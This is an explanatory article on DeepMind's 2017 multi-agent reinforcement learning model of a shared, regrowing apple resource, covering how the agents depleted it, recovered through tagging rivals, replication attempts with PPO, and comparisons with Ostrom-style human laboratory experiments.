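# DeepMind's 2017 multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation

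## What problem does the model address, and how does it work?

Perolat, Leibo and four colleagues at the AI company DeepMind and the University of Liverpool published *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* in 2017. They had twelve software agents harvest a shared, regrowing resource in a simple computer game. Each agent learned by trial and error and was rewarded only for what it gathered itself. The agents depleted the resource at first. The harvest later recovered, mainly because they learned to knock one another out of the game briefly, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment.

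### Common-pool resources and the prediction of overuse

The resource in the game represents what economists call common-pool resources, such as fisheries, groundwater, grazing land and irrigation systems. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2009) classified goods by how hard it is to keep people out and how much one person's use subtracts from what is left for others, treating both as matters of degree. Outsiders are hard to exclude from a fishery, and every fish caught leaves one fewer for everyone else. Food is also used up, but it is easy to keep from others. Weather forecasts are hard to withhold, but any number of people can use the same one.

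Renewable resources also have a stock and a flow. The stock is the fish in the sea, the flow is the new fish that each year adds, and the size of the flow depends on the stock. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) traces the usual mathematics to two papers of 1954, by the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer. In Schaefer's model a stock *S* grows each year by

$$G(S) = rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

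where *K* is the largest stock the environment can carry and *r* is a growth rate. Growth peaks at half of *K*. With *K* at 1,000 tonnes and *r* at 0.4, a stock of 500 tonnes yields 100 tonnes a year indefinitely, while a stock fished down to 100 tonnes yields only 36. Gordon's contribution was to show that when anyone may fish, competition eats up the surplus that coordinated users could have kept.

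Users of a shared resource may run down the stock even though they all lose by it, because each one keeps everything it takes and bears only a share of the damage. Suppose taking one more unit gains a user 1 but loses the group 3 in regrowth, split evenly among twelve users at 0.25 each. The taker comes out 0.75 ahead. If all twelve take the extra unit, each gains 1, loses 3 and ends at −2, but a user who holds back alone ends at −2.75. Taking is the better choice whatever the others do, so all twelve taking is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this outcome famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, and concluded that users would ruin a shared pasture unless an outside authority imposed rules on them.

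Ostrom spent much of her career studying cases in which users managed a shared resource themselves. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and coded the few with good enough records, which covered 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. As Ostrom reported in the published lecture, 33 of the fishing groups had informal rules about who could fish where and how much, and 18 of 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems performed well. Users who organised themselves had always agreed on who could use the resource and how to divide what it yielded, and they monitored one another and punished rule-breakers locally. These counts show that users can govern a resource themselves, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because well-documented cases are not a random sample of the world's commons.

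Ostrom also found that the pessimistic theory's predictions held up fairly well where people do not know one another and cannot communicate, and so cannot build agreements, norms and sanctions. The 2017 model comes very close to these conditions, since its agents have no means of talking. Her evidence therefore suggests that one should expect roughly what the theory predicts, which is overuse, so the interesting results are those that come afterwards.

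### Why the authors turned to learning agents

Experimenters had tried to find out what makes the difference by studying the dilemma in the laboratory. In the early designs, participants decided only how much to take each round. Game theory handles this well, because a single number per player gives a payoff table that a theorist can solve. But these designs leave out where and when people harvest, which matter a good deal in a real fishery. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), which Leibo co-wrote, still made the same criticism of lean designs with discrete actions and outcomes.

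In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues used an experiment closer to a video game. Five people steered avatars around a 29-by-29 grid for four minutes at a time, collecting tokens worth two cents each. Tokens regrew faster where more of them remained. A group that grabbed everything at once would collect little more than the 210 tokens it started with, while a careful group could reach about 665 by keeping the grid half full, much as Schaefer's formula would suggest, and clearing it at the end. In some periods, a player could also pay one token to take two from someone else.

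The payoff table of such a game is too large to write down. A player who picks one of eight moves a thousand times has 8 to the power of 1,000 possible sequences, before counting the ways of reacting to other players. Perolat and colleagues therefore replaced calculation with simulation. They put learning agents into a similar game and recorded what the agents came to do. They called their model reductionist, like those of game theory, and did not present it as more realistic. But it left out different things, and they hoped that its different assumptions would reveal something the older models had missed.

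### Gathering, the two-player forerunner

Three of the six researchers behind the model had already tried the approach on a smaller game. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating or defecting is a single act. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that in real life these words describe whole courses of behaviour, which people have to learn how to carry out. They treated cooperation and defection as properties of policies, where a policy is an agent's learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes.

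To test whether a game played over many steps is a social dilemma, researchers sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, play them against each other and average the payoffs. Let *R* be the average payoff to each player when both cooperate and *P* when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The game is a sequential social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and either *T* > *R* (greed makes defection tempting) or *P* > *S* (fear does), or both.

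In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect from a small supply of apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam at each other. An agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time, but neither agent gains or loses reward directly from a hit. The only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. The researchers varied how slowly apples came back and how long a hit agent stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting. The agents fired more when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for longer, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. When the researchers played aggressive policies against peaceful ones, most of the settings that qualified as dilemmas had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

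In Gathering, agents compete for apples but cannot permanently deplete them, because each apple returns after a fixed delay no matter how many the agents eat. The later paper's commons game keeps the apples and the beam, increases the number of agents to twelve, and makes regrowth depend on the apples the agents leave uneaten.

### The rules of the commons game

The game runs on a grid in episodes of 1,000 steps, after which everything resets. At each step, every agent chooses one of eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. An agent collects an apple by stepping onto it and receives a reward of 1 for doing so and 0 for anything else, as restated in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026). Perolat and colleagues designed the large open map in their main experiments so that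 one agent could not remove all the apples, but several at once easily could.

Each agent sees only part of the map, in a small colour image that covers 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. The agent itself appears in blue and all others in the same red, so it cannot tell a habitually aggressive agent from a harmless one. It also chooses its action from the current view alone. It therefore cannot punish or reward particular agents for what they did earlier, which rules out many of the strategies that game theorists use to explain cooperation, such as tit-for-tat.

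The regrowth rule carries the dilemma. For every bare spot where an apple can grow, the game counts the apples within a radius of 2 squares, and that count sets the chance of a new apple at each step. One divided by the chance gives the average wait, provided the count stays where it is:

| Apples within radius 2 | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never (until the episode ends) |
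| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

A full patch has no bare spots and grows nothing, while a nearly empty one has many bare spots that fill very slowly. The sustainable harvest is therefore largest somewhere in between, as in Schaefer's fishery. But an apple patch that loses its last apple grows nothing more for the rest of the episode unless apples survive close enough to reseed its edge, whereas Schaefer's fish recover from any stock above zero and can swim into a depleted area. Wu and Silva (2026), who use a later version called Harvest in *Gossip Agents*, also report that nothing regrows on a square where an agent is standing.

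The time-out beam replaces the fines of the laboratory game. It is 5 squares wide and reaches 20 squares ahead according to the paper's appendix, although the caption to the main training results gives a length of 10. Any agent in its path leaves the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit brings no direct reward or penalty to either side, but the victim loses 25 steps of harvesting and the tagger loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. Perolat and colleagues considered this more realistic than a fine because it changes what happens in the game and not just the score. Unlike a fine, it also temporarily reduces the number of agents harvesting.

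### How much the future counts

Agents in the model maximise discounted reward. Each step of delay multiplies an apple's value by a discount factor γ of 0.99, so an apple collected 10 steps from now is worth about 0.90 of an apple collected now, and one collected 100 steps from now about 0.37.

An agent next to the last apple in a patch can eat it now for a reward of 1, or leave it as seed for 100 steps and then eat whatever has grown. After discounting, two apples eaten then are worth 0.73 now and three are worth 1.10, so waiting is better if the patch will hold at least three. An agent alone with the patch can often expect that many if there are several bare spots around the apple, but one of twelve agents cannot. If it expects to get only a twelfth of what grows, the patch would have to hold about 33 apples to justify waiting, and another agent could eat the seed apple in the meantime.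 Discounting therefore very likely destroys the patch when there are eleven rivals, though it would not do so on its own. This is a rough estimate, and the agents don't calculate it, but it shows which choice their rewards favor.

In Gathering, more patient agents behaved worse. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor tagged rivals more readily, probably because the gain from tagging comes later, when they can collect apples undisturbed.

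### How the agents learn

Each agent has its own deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the agent's view and puts out eight numbers, one per action. Each number estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The agent learns by correcting these estimates. After taking action *a* on seeing *o*, receiving reward *r* and then seeing *o′*, it makes the change

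$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(o',b) - Q(o,a)\right]$$

where α sets the size of the correction. Say an agent had valued a step forward at 5. The step brings an apple, and the best action from the new position has a value of 6. The step now looks worth 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, and with α at 0.1 the estimate moves from 5 to about 5.19. In practice the network adjusts its weights on batches of stored experience, from which it keeps discarding the oldest. The rule as given here follows the Gathering paper. The formula printed in the commons paper lacks the γ, almost certainly by a slip, since its appendix gives 0.99 as the default discount rate.

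The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. An agent acts entirely at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions then falls steadily to 10 percent, where it stays. Firing the tagging beam is one of eight possible actions, so even an agent that gains nothing from tagging fires it at random about once every 80 steps. In a group of twelve, that adds up to about 150 random shots per episode. Most of them presumably hit nobody, but they keep giving every agent some experience of what tagging leads to.

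All twelve agents learn at the same time and independently. Each learns only from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other eleven as part of its environment. Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same situation keeps having the same range of consequences. That assumption fails here because the other agents are changing too, so learning is no longer guaranteed to settle on the best policy. Leibo and colleagues called this "a feature, not a bug" in work of this kind, since people who share a fishery also learn while their neighbours are learning.

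Perolat and colleagues distinguished a prescriptive aim, finding the learning rule that an agent ought to use, from a descriptive one, finding out what behaviour emerges when agents with a given rule learn side by side. Their aim was descriptive, so a group that depleted its resource was a valid result, and they had no reason to tune the agents until they conserved it.

There is less agreement about what the agents represent. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's announcement of the Gathering work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) offered trained agents as an approximation to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economics. The Gathering paper more modestly states that the agents do not reason about one another's learning and that the model covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit. This description fits the agents better, because a small network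 without memory that corrects its estimates a little at a time is closer to habit than to deliberation. The paper on the commons game also emphasizes trial and error.

### Four measures of group behaviour

A rising score shows that a single learner is improving, but when twelve learners have conflicting interests, one agent's score is a poor measure of how the group is doing. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four social outcome metrics. In the formulas, *N* is the number of agents, *T* the number of steps in an episode, *Rⁱ* the total reward of agent *i*, and 𝔼 an average over episodes.

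Efficiency is the group's total harvest per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

If one agent collects 120 apples in an episode and the other eleven collect 10 each, the group has 230 apples and *U* is 0.23. (The paper's wording calls this an average over players, but the printed formula divides by time.)

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

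$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i<j} |R^i - R^j|$$

where *H* is the group's total harvest and the sum takes each pair of agents once. In the same example, the lucky agent differs from each of the eleven others by 110 apples, and those eleven do not differ among themselves, so the sum is 1,210. Dividing it by 12 × 230 = 2,760 gives 0.44, and *E* comes to about 0.56. Identical harvests give 1, even if they are identically miserable, and a single agent that takes everything brings *E* down to 1/12.

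Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t^1 + t^2 + \dots + t^N}{N}\right]$$

Here *tⁱ* is the average step at which agent *i* receives a reward. Steady harvesting through a 1,000-step episode gives an *S* of about 500. If the agents harvest at an even rate but the apples run out at step 500, *S* is about 250. *S* is of little use without *U* because it measures when the agents harvest apples, not how plentiful the apples are, so a group that finds one apple every hundred steps can score as high as a group with abundant apples.

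Peace counts the steps that agents spend in play and not in time-out:

$$P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{T}$$

where *D* is the number of steps in time-out, added up over all agents. If each of twelve agents takes ten hits in an episode, each sits out 250 steps. *D* is then 3,000, and *P* is 12 − 3,000 / 1,000 = 9. Caftory and colleagues divide the result by the number of agents, which turns the 9 into 0.75, so values of *P* from different papers need rescaling before anyone compares them.

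The original scale is easy to interpret. A *P* of 9 means that an average of nine agents are in play at a time, which is the effective population of the game. A lower *P* therefore means more conflict, but also less pressure on the apples because fewer agents are eating them.

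## What did the agents learn to do?

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, where even a player moving at random sometimes eats every apple. The agent's harvest rose steadily during training, and it ended up following close to the best possible route around the apples. A lone agent can also ruin its supply, but it bears the whole loss, so it always gains by switching to a more sustainable strategy. These agents can learn to leave apples uneaten when nobody else is there to take them, so it is unlikely that the groups of twelve overharvested simply because the algorithm could not learn to hold back.

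### Three phases on the open map

The researchers then put twelve agents on the large open map and tracked the four social outcome metrics over thousands of episodes. They divided the results into three phases, which they called naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

Naïvety lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by wandering at random and eating any apples they found. Apples were so plentiful that the group's harvest was already close to its peak. The agents then learned to head for the densest clusters of apples. They also learned not to use the time-out beam, because they gained nothing from it, and peace rose steadily.

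Some of that rise probably came from the training schedule. Twelve agents acting entirely at random fire up to 1,500 shots per episode, and they fire fewer as the share of random actions falls. With fewer hits, more agents were in play at any moment. Each agent was also getting better at finding apples, and sustainability was already declining.

Around episode 900 it dropped sharply, and the harvest collapsed. At the low point of the tragedy phase, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. In a video of play after 1,100 episodes of training, the apples are gone about 500 steps in, and none grow back until the game resets. Perolat and colleagues describe this episode as 1,100 steps long but give 1,000 steps elsewhere. Either way, the agents spend about half of it with nothing to eat.

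The recovery, or maturity phase, began around episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, the agents learned to tag a rival and take the apple it would otherwise have eaten. They then began tagging one another when apples were less scarce, and later when they were plentiful. Peace fell steadily from then on, while efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their original levels. In a video of play after 3,900 episodes, the apples last to the end.

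### Why the harvest recovered

The group harvests more while its members spend more time attacking each other. Perolat and colleagues attribute this to the smaller effective population, which puts less pressure on the apples.

The fishery from the previous section, which can grow at most 100 tonnes a year, shows why this works. Twelve boats that each land 10 tonnes a year take 120 tonnes in total and will eventually empty it. If three of the twelve are always stuck in harbour, the other nine fish as hard as before but take only 90 tonnes, and a fishery that starts full settles at a stock of about 660 tonnes.

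To test the explanation, the researchers trained a similar group without the tagging beam. Sustainability ended considerably lower than in the group that could tag, and the agents often ran out of apples before the end of an episode. If trial and error had taught the agents to hold back, this group should have recovered too. The recovery on the open map is therefore evidence that agents learned to remove their competitors rather than to hold back.

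The control run showed that on the open map, trial-and-error learning succeeded only when the agents could also remove each other from play. Later descriptions sometimes obscure this. Caftory and colleagues, who reproduced the collapse and recovery in a single run, describe maturity as a phase in which agents adopt more sustainable harvesting strategies. Perolat and colleagues were more careful and put "solved" in quotation marks when they wrote that the agents had solved the tragedy of the commons. But the published version of their paper ends by suggesting that trial-and-error learning alone may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource, which is too generous for the open map.

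It is unclear how regular the three phases are. In the reviews published by NIPS 2017, where the paper appeared, one reviewer asked how many runs the training curves average and what the shading around them represents. The final version does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot tell whether the collapse always comes near episode 900 or whether some groups never recover. Two of the three reviewers also asked for the code.

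The paper gives the beam's length as 10 squares in one place and 20 in another. A 20-square beam reaches as far as an agent can see, while a 10-square beam reaches half as far. The harvest's recovery depends on agents hitting each other with the beam, so anyone who rebuilds the experiment from the paper has to guess at a setting that could well determine whether the harvest recovers and how fast.

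A reviewer also suggested comparing the time-out with a plain penalty. That would have been a good test of the mechanism, because a penalty discourages an agent without taking it off the map. If the harvest had also recovered under penalties, the smaller effective population could not have fully explained the recovery.

### One agent with a beam

Economists' standard remedy for overuse is to give the resource an owner. Someone who can fence off a pasture collects all its future grass and so has a reason not to overgraze it. Perolat and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would learn to do something similar on their own. They gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, reasoning that an agent needs some advantage to keep others out.

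That agent learned to hold a territory. In a typical episode it stayed in the lower left corner of the map and tagged others that came in. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random seeds, the taggers covered less ground than the others and collected more apples. They generally kept a healthy stock inside their territories, while the eleven agents without a beam stripped most of the rest of the map.

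It is less clear that the tagger was careful with its apples. Since one agent cannot deplete the open map, a large enough territory with a single resident might stay well stocked however greedily the resident eats. The small-map experiment is better evidence of restraint, because even a random player can wipe out the supply there. The territory experiment does show that an agent can learn to exclude others without being directly rewarded for it, and that it gets more apples by doing so.

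By learning to use the beam, the agents also change what kind of good the apples are, because their use of it determines how hard it is to keep others out. In most models, the modeller sets that difficulty in advance. Perolat and colleagues point to similar arrangements among people, including the territories of lobster fishers in Maine and Northumberland. Participants in an earlier laboratory game much like theirs also divided the resource into territories.

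### Walls and inequality

A group in which only one agent can tag is a special case, so the researchers returned to groups in which all twelve agents could tag and changed the map instead. They built four maps to vary how easily an agent could defend a region. Three of them have the same number of apples in the same places and differ only in their walls, so comparing them isolates the effect of the walls. On the fourth, apples are closer together in the top left region, so they grow back faster there.

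| Map | Ease of exclusion | Inequality | Lead of the most successful early agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entrance to each region, equal regions | Easy | Higher | Temporary |
| One entrance to each region, one richer region | Easy | Higher | Lasting |
| Three entrances to each region | Harder | Lower | None |
| No interior walls | Hardest | Lower | None |

Harvests were more unequal where a region had only one entrance. The first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the apples for a long time.

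To see whether such a lead lasted, the researchers picked the agent with the best results in the first 1,000 episodes on each map and followed it through the rest of training. Only its harvest after those episodes can show whether the lead lasted, because the best of twelve agents will look successful over the period used to select it even if it was only lucky. The early leader eventually lost its advantage on the map with equal regions, but the other agents never caught up on the map with one richer region.

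A likely reason is that when regions are equally good, agents that learn to guard an entrance later can do as well as the first agent that did. When one region is better than all the others, an agent that already holds it can keep earning more reward even after its rivals have learned the same skill.

### Is tagging worth it?

The experiments so far show what the agents learned to do, but not whether any one agent would have done better by behaving differently. For two players, a small payoff table shows this. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) note in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that such tables become unwieldy with more players. A table for twelve players with two choices each would have 4,096 cells (2¹²).

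The problem is simpler if the players are interchangeable, because each one's payoff then depends only on its own choice and how many of the others make each choice. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) drew these payoffs as a pair of curves, one for each choice. One of his examples was hockey players who went without helmets because everyone else did, though most would have been happy with a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

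In the Schelling diagrams of the commons game, each agent chooses between a policy that tags and one that does not. The horizontal axis shows the number of non-taggers. One curve shows what a tagger collects on average, another what a non-tagger collects, and a third the average over all twelve agents. An agent's better choice is the one with the higher payoff for a given number of non-taggers among the other eleven.

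Suppose that, in a group of twelve players, a tagger collects 30 apples plus 5 for every player who does not tag, and a non-tagger always collects 20. Tagging is then better whatever the others do, so in the Nash equilibrium all twelve tag and each collects 30. If six players stopped tagging, the six remaining taggers would collect 60 each and the others 20, for an average of 40. The group would collect more apples, but the six who stopped tagging would each collect 10 fewer.

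These numbers are invented, but Perolat and colleagues found the same general pattern after 3,000 episodes of training. Taggers earned more than non-taggers at every point on the diagram, so the equilibrium is for everyone to tag. The published text puts the group's highest average harvest at seven non-taggers and five taggers, though one NIPS reviewer thought the curve looked higher at six. Either way, the group would do better if about half of its members never fired.

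Tagging reduces the pressure on the apples, but self-interest leads agents to tag more than is good for the group, which creates a second social dilemma. When there are more than five non-taggers, turning another tagger into a non-tagger helps the remaining taggers and hurts the other non-taggers. This is probably because the taggers then have fewer rivals that can tag them, while the non-taggers crowd together on undefended ground.

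Schelling described a very similar pattern, which he identified with the problem of the commons. Each driver who switches highways reduces congestion on the first and adds to it on the second. In such cases, the best outcome for the group can leave some people worse off than they would be at equilibrium, unless the winners compensate them or everyone takes turns. Agents that cannot talk, remember or recognise one another cannot arrange compensation or turn-taking.

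The equilibrium shows only that an agent offered a choice between having the tagging beam and not having it should take the beam. The researchers estimated payoffs for two types of agent, which the appendix describes as players with and without the ability to tag. They did not search through all the policies an agent could follow, such as firing only at intruders near its own apples. In the appendix, they also applied the method to other pairs, including fast and slow agents, agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, and agents with larger and smaller networks.

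The incentives were different after 500 episodes, in the middle of the naïvety phase. At that point, when any other agent switched from tagging to not tagging, returns fell for taggers and non-taggers alike. Yet the agents were learning not to tag during this period, because tagging did not benefit the agent that did it. These results suggest that the decline in tagging contributed to the collapse, along with better harvesting, because it left more agents on the map consuming the resource.

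### Greater skill, smaller harvest

A single agent collects more reward as it learns, but in the commons game agents can become more skilled and collect less. Perolat and colleagues considered this the most interesting part of their model for reinforcement learning researchers. During the tragedy phase, the agents were far better at reaching apples than they had been at the start, but they collected less than half as many. An engineer looking only at the reward curves might suspect unstable training or a bad parameter and try to fix a learning algorithm that was working correctly.

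A reward curve would show the harvest falling by more than half, but it would not reveal the cause, and it would be even less help with the recovery. The group gathers roughly the same number of apples early in training and in maturity. Early on, inexperienced agents wander through a well-stocked field, while later, skilled agents keep the field stocked by repeatedly knocking each other out of the game. Perolat and colleagues overstated the case a little when they wrote that nobody could have detected such events without the social outcome metrics and their other analyses. They expected the same difficulty in other games where the players' interests partly conflict.

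## Do the results hold for other learning algorithms and for people?

All the agents in the 2017 experiments learned with a deep Q-network (DQN). Caftory and colleagues trained agents on the game with DQN and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the policy-gradient methods that most multi-agent researchers now prefer. Both groups received the same reward of 1 per apple. The DQN agents depleted the apples and later recovered, as in the original. The PPO agents also depleted the apples but never recovered, whatever settings the researchers chose and however long the training ran.

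### Why PPO agents might stay in the collapse

A DQN agent estimates what each action is worth and usually takes the best one. A PPO agent instead gives each action a probability. After a stretch of play, 512 steps in this case, it makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. PPO limits how far one update can move these probabilities by tracking the ratio

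$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability of action *a* when the agent sees *o*. With the setting that Caftory and colleagues used, an update gains nothing by pushing ρ above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. An action with a probability of 10 percent therefore rises to roughly 12 percent at most. The agent then throws the 512 steps away and collects new ones.

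Caftory and colleagues suspect the problem is that PPO discards old experience. Once everyone overharvests, each new batch comes only from a stripped map, and a PPO agent has nothing else to learn from. A DQN agent also learns from stored experience, some of which may date from before the collapse. The researchers did not test this conjecture in isolation, which they could have done by giving PPO a store of old experience or by shrinking DQN's.

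Two details of the original experiment make the conjecture less convincing. The recovery began about 600 episodes after the collapse, so each agent would have had to store at least 600,000 steps to still have any experience from before the collapse. Perolat and colleagues do not report how many steps the agents stored. The agents also recovered by learning to tag rivals when apples were scarce, which they would hardly have learned from experience of a time when apples were plentiful and tagging gained them nothing.

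Random actions may matter more, although this is an inference that Caftory and colleagues did not test either. A tenth of a DQN agent's actions stay random, so it never entirely stops firing the beam. PPO does not guarantee a minimum rate of firing. If a PPO agent learns early that firing wastes time, its probability of firing can fall close to zero, and it will then have few hits to learn from when apples run short. Caftory and colleagues added a bonus for varied behaviour, but they cut its weight from 0.1 to 0.01 during training.

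The evidence from this comparison is fairly limited. It includes a single DQN run, and the paper describes the PPO failure without showing a training curve or stating the number of runs. The researchers also wrote their own version of PPO, used five agents instead of the original twelve, and gave them larger networks. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

### The collapse recurs more often than the recovery

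Other groups of learners have produced similar results. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), selfish agents in the Harvest game did well at first, but as they became better at collecting apples, they depleted them earlier and earlier in the episode. The study measures sustainability as the average point in the episode at which apples are collected, on a scale from 0 to 1, so harvesting evenly throughout scores 0.5. The selfish agents scored 0.1, which means the apples lasted a fifth of the episode if the agents harvested at a steady rate until none were left.

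Independent actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, followed a similar pattern in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). Their harvest rose steeply to an early peak, and by the end of training they left hardly any apples on the map. The A3C agents in the 2018 Harvest game did not recover either.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of learning agents, includes a version of the 2017 game called Commons Harvest: Open. Self-interested agents trained on it also failed to harvest sustainably. Some of them had trained among aggressive partners and quickly tagged anyone nearby, so being quick to tag does not make an agent careful with apples. This is consistent with the 2017 explanation, which depends on tagging reducing the number of harvesters rather than making each one more careful.

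One partial exception is *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (2020), which describes policy-gradient agents that first learned to harvest faster and avoid using the beam, while sustainability fell. They then began to compete and fire at each other, and sustainability rose as peace declined. This happened in both systems the study compares. Policy-gradient learners can evidently discover tagging and harvest more sustainably as a result. It is less clear that these agents ever emptied the map as thoroughly as the PPO agents did, so the study doesn't establish that they can recover from a full collapse.

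The depletion is fairly robust, but researchers have so far shown the recovery only in DQN agents under particular settings. This matters for interpreting the model because the theory of common-pool resources doesn't cover how a harvester stores its memories or how often it acts at random.

### A different reward

Caftory and colleagues got PPO agents out of the collapse by changing their rewards. In their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, a neural network shared by all the agents computes each agent's reward from its view and action, replacing the fixed reward of 1 per apple.

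To train this network, a program scores finished episodes on a social outcome metric, such as efficiency, and compares them in pairs. Let *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ be the total rewards that the network assigns to episodes *x* and *y*. The network's estimate that *x* is the better episode is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

With totals of 3 and 2, for example, the estimated probability that *x* scored better is about 73 percent. If *x* scored better, training raises this estimate, and does so more strongly when the gap between the scores is large. The network must therefore learn which individual actions tend to occur in good episodes.

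Caftory and colleagues ran two variants five times each, one comparing whole episodes and the other comparing the records of single agents, and both led to stable cooperation. In the whole-episode variant, the network learned to give less reward for an isolated apple than for one with four neighbours, without being given the rules for how apples regrow. The single-agent variant did not make this distinction, yet did about as well overall. When the program scored episodes on efficiency and equality together, equality stayed high and efficiency did not fall.

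These agents are no longer self-interested in the 2017 paper's sense, because the group's score now affects what each one learns to pursue. Their success shows that PPO can learn sustainable harvesting in this game when the reward favours it, so the earlier failure was not due to PPO being unable to learn it at all.

### People need to talk first

Perolat and colleagues wrote that territories had also "emerged spontaneously" in a similar laboratory game, citing Janssen and Ostrom's *TURFS in the lab* (2008). Nobody assigned territories in that experiment, and the resource was open to everyone in all three rounds. But participants kept depleting it rapidly as long as they could not communicate. After talking face to face, they divided up the space and slowed their harvesting in other ways.

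Some participants had previously taken part in an experiment with private property, and they largely copied its rules. Newcomers needed an extra round to use the resource equally well, but invented a wider range of arrangements. "Spontaneously" is fair in the sense that the experimenters did not impose the territories, but it could mislead readers because the people negotiated and the agents did not.

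*Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) tested private property directly. Thirty-three groups of five students collected tokens on a shared grid for three rounds of about four minutes, without communicating. In the first round every group stripped the grid, on average within 82 seconds, leaving nothing to collect for the rest of the round. Participants collected about 180 tokens each, when a well-paced group could have collected around 540 each. Students who came back for another session did the same, so they probably hadn't just misunderstood the game.

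Before the second round, some groups could vote to give each member a fifth of the grid, and everyone who voted in favour paid 50 tokens. The computer caught thieves 10 percent of the time and fined them. Nine of the 20 groups with a vote adopted the rule. They collected 278 tokens per person and their tokens lasted 290 seconds, compared with 178 tokens and 86 seconds in the groups that voted it down. Groups that had the rule imposed on them did about as well as those that adopted it. This agrees with the 2017 finding that exclusion protects a resource, although here the experimenters designed the boundaries and the computer enforced them.

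All groups returned to open access in the third round. Groups that had never had property rights emptied the grid as fast as before, which the researchers called "a surprising lack of spontaneous learning". Groups that had voted for property did somewhat better than in the first round, but members who had voted against it gained most, because others were now holding back.

In the first round, groups with a wider spread between their members' harvests collected more in total. Janssen and colleagues attribute this to a few participants who moved slowly, which left more tokens to regrow for the rest. This incidental result comes closest to the 2017 explanation, because a slow player reduces harvesting much as an agent in time-out does, though the reduction here was accidental and didn't come from conflict.

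### Fines and time-outs

In the 2010 laboratory game that inspired the time-out beam, players could fine one another. Janssen and his colleagues had 33 groups play six four-minute periods, with different combinations of fines and text chat. When groups had neither, they used up the tokens in about 90 seconds, and faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Early in training, practice also made depletion worse for the DQN agents.

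Chat added about 92 tokens per period to a baseline of 298. Fines alone added about 4, with a standard error of 22, which is indistinguishable from no effect even before subtracting the cost of the fines. The benefit of chat lasted after the experimenters switched it off, while groups that began with fines alone harvested less in later periods. Fines had raised harvests in earlier, simpler experiments, where players chose only how much to harvest. In the spatial game, fined players without chat could not tell whether they had been fined for their speed, location or greed, and they kept harvesting like everyone else. Players who could chat slowed down after a fine.

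Janssen, in *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, suggests that talking works even when nobody can enforce a promise because most participants in such experiments are conditional cooperators. They take less if they expect others to do the same, and talking lets them signal that they will. Talking does not always work, but co-author Allen Lee said in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a university press release, that cooperation broke down only when one or two members ignored the group's rules.

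The failure of fines does not directly test the 2017 mechanism, however, because a fined player keeps harvesting and a tagged agent does not. A reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues did not see why this difference made the beam more realistic, as they claimed, rather than just a different incentive. The objection seems right. Fishers can keep a rival off the water, but seldom as easily or anonymously as the agents do. Players in the 2010 experiment often avoided fining others because they feared retaliation, whereas the agents cannot tell who hit them.

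### What the comparison says about trial and error

Janssen and Leibo, who had worked on opposite sides of this comparison, later co-wrote a review with Hertz and colleagues. They contrast the 2017 agents, whose territories increased inequality, with people who could talk but not punish and who divided the space into regions of equal size. The two cases differ in both the players and what they could do, so the contrast is suggestive but cannot show whether talking, being unable to punish or a human sense of fairness produced the equal shares.

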